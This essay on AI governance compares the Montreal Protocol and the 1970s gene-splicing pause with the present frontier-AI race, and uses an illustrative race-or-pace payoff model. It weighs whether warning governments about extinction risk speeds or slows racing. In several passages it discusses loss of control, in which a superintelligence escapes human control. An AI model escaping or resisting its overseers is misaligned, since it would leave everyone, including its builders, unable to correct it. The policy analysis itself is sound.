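Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had measured it. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere. There, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

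The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss then fell from more than 15% in 1979 to less than 5% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to cooperate on research, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

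In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments accepted this costly limit before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In a 1992 article in *International Organization* (Volume 46, Number 1), Haas credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, especially in US agencies and the United Nations, with getting the evidence to governments and companies and building support for controls.

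Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had studied chemistry at Oxford and worked as a research chemist, but her government resisted deep cuts to CFCs in international negotiations until 1987. This position was in line with the interests of ICI, a large British producer of the chemicals. Her public position changed in September 1988, when she warned about the ozone layer in a speech to the Royal Society, and the following March she hosted an international conference on saving it. Her scientific training may have helped her judge the evidence, but it didn't make Britain act before the United States did.

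The prospect of substitutes for CFCs made the treaty easier to accept, but they were not ready when governments signed it. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it accepted the need for some international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which the treaty helped to do.

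DuPont's next decision is good evidence that information mattered too. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. On March 15 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes for CFCs can't have improved much in those three weeks. But the company already faced a 50% cut, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so giving them up was much easier than it would be for an AI company to give up its main product.

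The United States also had little reason to wait for other countries. Its officials estimated that preventing skin cancer would be worth far more than cutting CFCs would cost, even if the country acted alone. In the race-or-pace game, by contrast, a state that paces alone ends up worse off while its rival gets ahead. The Montreal negotiators did worry that factories would move to countries outside the treaty, so they restricted trade in CFCs with those countries.

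### The gene-splicing pause

Biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s restrained themselves before any government required it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request.

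In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume research on recombinant DNA. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, using stricter laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

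Political leaders had little to do with this. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The episode is therefore weak evidence that informing politicians leads to restraint, but better evidence that developers sometimes mean what they say about danger. Berg and his colleagues postponed their own experiments, whereas in September 2026 most AI executives were calling for a slower pace but still training models.

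The biologists found it easier to stop, though. Most of them depended on public money, a seven-month delay did little more than hold up some papers, and Genentech, the company that did most to turn gene splicing into a business, wasn't founded until 1976. They also developed a practical way to make the work safer, while Evan Hubinger says nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Asilomar also left out biological weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons program, even though it had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no provision for inspections. Scientists who worked openly could restrain one another, but they had no influence over a government working in secret.

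### How similar is AI?

| Case | Harm people could see | Main actors | Commercial stake | Checking compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International atomic control, 1946 | Two destroyed cities | Two governments | Small | Hard, needed inspectors in a closed country |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | None from missile defenses | Two governments | Mostly defense contractors | Fairly easy by satellite |
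| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A hole in the ozone layer | A few large producers and their governments | Modest for the largest producer | Fairly easy, with few factories |
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | None | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | Very small | Hard, but scientists knew one another's work |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Hacking, but no catastrophe | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Companies worth trillions of dollars | Hard, with no agreed method |

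Visible harm matters less than one might expect. Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb, while biologists paused their gene-splicing work before it had hurt anyone. A serious AI accident may therefore not persuade governments in the way some people hope. A visible disaster may convince leaders that a technology is powerful, which can make them want it more.

Leaders accepted limits more readily when their country could gain from restraint, or lose little by it, and could see whether others were complying. Understanding the danger helped them see such opportunities. The Montreal Protocol depended on Molina and Rowland's theory, without which nobody would have known to limit CFCs. But understanding alone was never enough to overcome a strong military rivalry. These are only a few famous cases, and different ones might lead to a different conclusion.

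AI combines some of the hardest features of these cases. Like nuclear weapons, it offers a military advantage, but private companies develop most of it, and they have far more at stake than DuPont did. Loss of control is as hard to picture as ozone depletion was in 1974, and no measurement comparable to the one over Antarctica has yet shown how close it is. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI has no obvious point at which more becomes useless, whereas a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack. That eventually made it easier for the superpowers to limit their arsenals.

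AI is easier to control in at least one respect, because only a few companies can build frontier models and they depend on scarce advanced chips. Governments could therefore monitor them more easily than thousands of biology laboratories. Missile treaties relied on satellites for verification, and the Montreal Protocol worked partly because there were few factories to monitor. For AI, governments would need an equally dependable way to see what happens inside a data center, and companies would need a safer product to sell instead, as DuPont had with its substitutes.

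## Could persuading governments make matters worse?

A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, and governments may care more about the power than the danger. In 1940 a frightening memorandum by two physicists led Britain to start work on an atomic bomb. Warnings meant to slow AI down could similarly speed it up.

The race-or-pace game shows how. Racing alone is worth 5 − 20*p* in the game, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, and pacing together is worth 3. But the 5 reflects a belief about the value of winning. If an official values winning alone at *W* and expects the rival to pace, racing looks better whenever *W* − 20*p* is more than 3.

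| What the official believes about AI | *W* | Risk | Payoff from racing alone | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest product, little danger | 3.2 | 2% | 2.8 | Pace |
| Great power, little danger | 10 | 2% | 9.6 | Race |
| Great power, substantial danger | 10 | 20% | 6 | Race |
| Great power, extreme danger | 10 | 40% | 2 | Pace |

Suppose a briefing moves an official from the first row to the third. The official now thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as before, but switches from pacing to racing. With *W* at 10, pacing looks better only once the risk passes 35%. An official in the second row, which is roughly where Trump stands, would race anyway, so in this game hearing about the danger can't make things worse. The numbers are made up, but the example suggests that warning governments is riskiest when they haven't yet thought much about advanced AI.

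### Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He warned in one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, of new weapons of mass death and of "extreme safety risks" once AI starts rapidly improving itself. But he thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks in that war's 100-hour ground campaign and destroyed more than 3,000.

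Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to cheat. Arms control in the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so building some more in violation of the treaty would have gained either side little, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might win outright. He therefore wanted democracies to build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. They would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

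This plan works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Trump has so far treated the American lead as a reason to avoid guardrails. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

Five months after the essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea of a government project. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill such orders before others. It attached no safety conditions, although it described AGI as surpassing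 the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners approved the report. One, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

It is hard to tell how much Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. The proposal was also discussed on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction from AI. In the thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one distressed commenter wrote "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner. The comment doesn't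 establish that he influenced the Commission. The Commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it might have made a similar proposal anyway.

Military thinkers who are convinced that AI is dangerous may still want to race, as Aschenbrenner does. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race and avert the existential risks it would still face after winning.

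### How Washington has used the idea since

The government program closest to the Commission's project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission aims to use AI for scientific research, not to build AGI. In July 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that Republican lawmakers repeatedly described the mission as essential to staying ahead of China.

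A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. The administration now uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the statement doesn't prove that it wants to build machines that outthink everyone. But a worried official in Beijing might read it that way.

In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which he said would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have or who would oversee it. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, which suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. But the force later told frontier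 developers to hire outside safety auditors, so this view of AI can lead to some oversight as well as to racing.

Persuading governments can also make slowing down look reckless. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that an administration that considers a technological lead essential to national security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. This matches Trump's response to Amodei's proposal.

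### Is there really a race between states?

Some security experts think it is wrong to describe AGI development as a race between two governments. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and other groups discussed the idea at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that several of them argued that competition between companies was setting the pace and that governments were mostly reacting. They thought China's strategy was less about AGI than about spreading existing AI through factories and hospitals. They also doubted that a Manhattan Project would work for AI, because the original relied on secrecy and government control, while AI research is mostly private, global and fairly open.

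If these experts were right about China, declaring a race could help start one. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to make extraordinary efforts once its leaders took AGI seriously, and an American crash program would likely persuade them to do so.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, goes much further in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He thinks the race story is an example of securitization, which here means exaggerating a threat for gain. Defense contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from talk of a Chinese victory, and AI companies benefit from talk of both paradise and apocalypse. One of the 12 commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was then a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Lindsay also argues that war depends on human judgment about goals and values, which AI cannot replace.

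He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. That looks far too confident after a year in which AI agents broke into companies and began to speed up AI research. But his point about incentives would hold even if AGI arrived soon. He also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in US data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about one six-hundredth of that, which supports the view that companies are doing most of the racing.

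Other critics do expect superintelligence but think a national project would be self-defeating. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage such a project, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking data centers, rather than let one country dominate them. The experts at the Capitol described this kind of danger as escalation over AI and distinguished it from escalation through AI, in which AI used for hacking or military decisions causes a conflict by mistake. Aschenbrenner admits that the temptation to strike first would be tremendous, so his plan could itself start a war.

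### Secrecy, state power and hasty rules

A government that took control of frontier AI could protect it better from spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn about safety problems. The public knows what many AI researchers fear because Jacob Coxon and his colleagues posted it on X, and some of those posts might have been crimes if they had been working on a classified project.

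Military control could also weaken safeguards. Anthropic could insist on extra safeguards in its talks with the Pentagon, but nobody inside a government project would be able to make such a demand and walk away if it was refused.

A state that controlled superintelligence could also use it against its own people. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect rights.

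AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Cheap monitoring would let the state punish every minor offense, including those that police now sensibly ignore. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. The US road safety regulator made Tesla recall it in 2022, although human drivers do the same every day. More seriously, if AI agents replaced most officials, a few people at the top could carry out decisions that now require the cooperation of thousands. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator with a robotic army and police would no longer need to fear coups or uprisings, and the same would be true of an elected president who decided not to leave office.

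But keeping governments ignorant could lead to the absent Leviathan, in which companies, criminals or other groups with AGI overwhelm a state that hasn't adapted. Bullock and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare for AGI and use it, with human oversight, privacy technology and limits on centralized control. Their paper is theoretical, since no state has had AGI, but it gives a good reason to consider who would control AI as well as how fast it improves.

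Frightened governments can also write bad laws that last. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It set 16 of the law's surveillance provisions to expire, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and American law still does. The act also stopped the United States from sharing that information with Britain, its partner in the wartime project, and Britain then built its own bomb.

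AI rules have so far been easier to undo than the PATRIOT Act. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Part of the reason may be that the order placed duties on companies, whereas the PATRIOT Act gave powers to agencies that wanted to keep them. If so, a law that lets officials take over or secretly direct AI development would be more worrying than one that requires companies to test their models. The risk of hasty legislation is also a reason to inform officials early, because they could then draft a law before an emergency.

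### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object that warnings of extinction take attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, misinformation and surveillance. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection depends on the assumption that people who worry more about one danger of AI worry less about others.

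Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly varied which news headlines people saw. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate harms, and some described its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about AI's different effects.

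The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between these risks. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

The experiments can't show how officials would respond. Reading a few headlines is very different from months of briefings and lobbying, and survey participants can worry about every risk without having to choose which to act on. Ministers have limited staff and legislatures have limited days to debate and vote, so an official could care about both biased hiring software and superintelligence and still have time for only one bill.

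There is little sign that warnings about extinction have crowded out work on present harms in American states. In the first half of 2026, the states kept passing laws on chatbots but passed none on frontier safety. They might have passed even more laws on present harms without the warnings, but extinction clearly does not dominate their agenda. The objection is more plausible for international summits, where leaders meet for only a day or two and the host decides what they discuss.

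### Would it be safer to say nothing?

Governments were competing over AI well before leading developers signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Warnings of extinction therefore didn't start the competition, though they could still intensify it.

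Ignorance of AI's dangers doesn't hold governments back. Trump doesn't believe in them and wants AI development to go faster. Companies and investors constantly tell governments how powerful AI will become, and they would continue even if everyone worried about extinction stopped speaking up. Officials would then hear the reasons to race but not the reasons for caution.

Understanding loss of control is also different from understanding military advantage, because a superintelligence that escaped human control, unlike a missile, would not serve anyone, including the country that built it. An official who understood this would raise the estimate of *p* and might also lower *W*, because coming first is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built. If *W* fell from 10 to 5, a 20% risk would be enough to make pacing the better choice.

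Aschenbrenner would answer that officials can't learn about AI's danger without also learning about its power. The two are connected, since an AI must be very powerful to take over. But Trump already believes AI is powerful and doesn't believe it is dangerous, so telling him about loss of control would mostly inform him about the danger. The case for warning governments is weaker where leaders see AI as little more than a useful product, especially if their country could build superintelligence itself. Britain's leaders have accepted the danger without trying to win a race to superintelligence, but Britain had little chance of winning one.

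### Which beliefs favor restraint?

| Question | Answer that favors racing | Answer that favors restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the winner control superintelligence? | Yes, or with a little extra time | Not with any method now in sight |
| What would the rival do if this country slowed down? | Keep racing | Slow down too, out of the same fear |
| Would anyone detect cheating? | Only when it was too late | Early enough to respond |

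If officials think that AI will bring decisive power and that its owner can control it, they have a strong reason to race, whatever their rival does. Fear of losing control weakens that reason. But officials who have this fear and also expect the rival to cheat undetected may still race, hoping to slow down near the end, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's position.

Two rival countries are most likely to show restraint if the leaders of each believe that neither country could control superintelligence at the current pace, that the other's leaders know this, and that each side would catch the other cheating in time. Officials who hold only the first belief may want to slow down but be afraid to go first. A briefing on how AI could escape control addresses only the first belief, so officials would also need evidence about what the rival thinks and how inspections could work.
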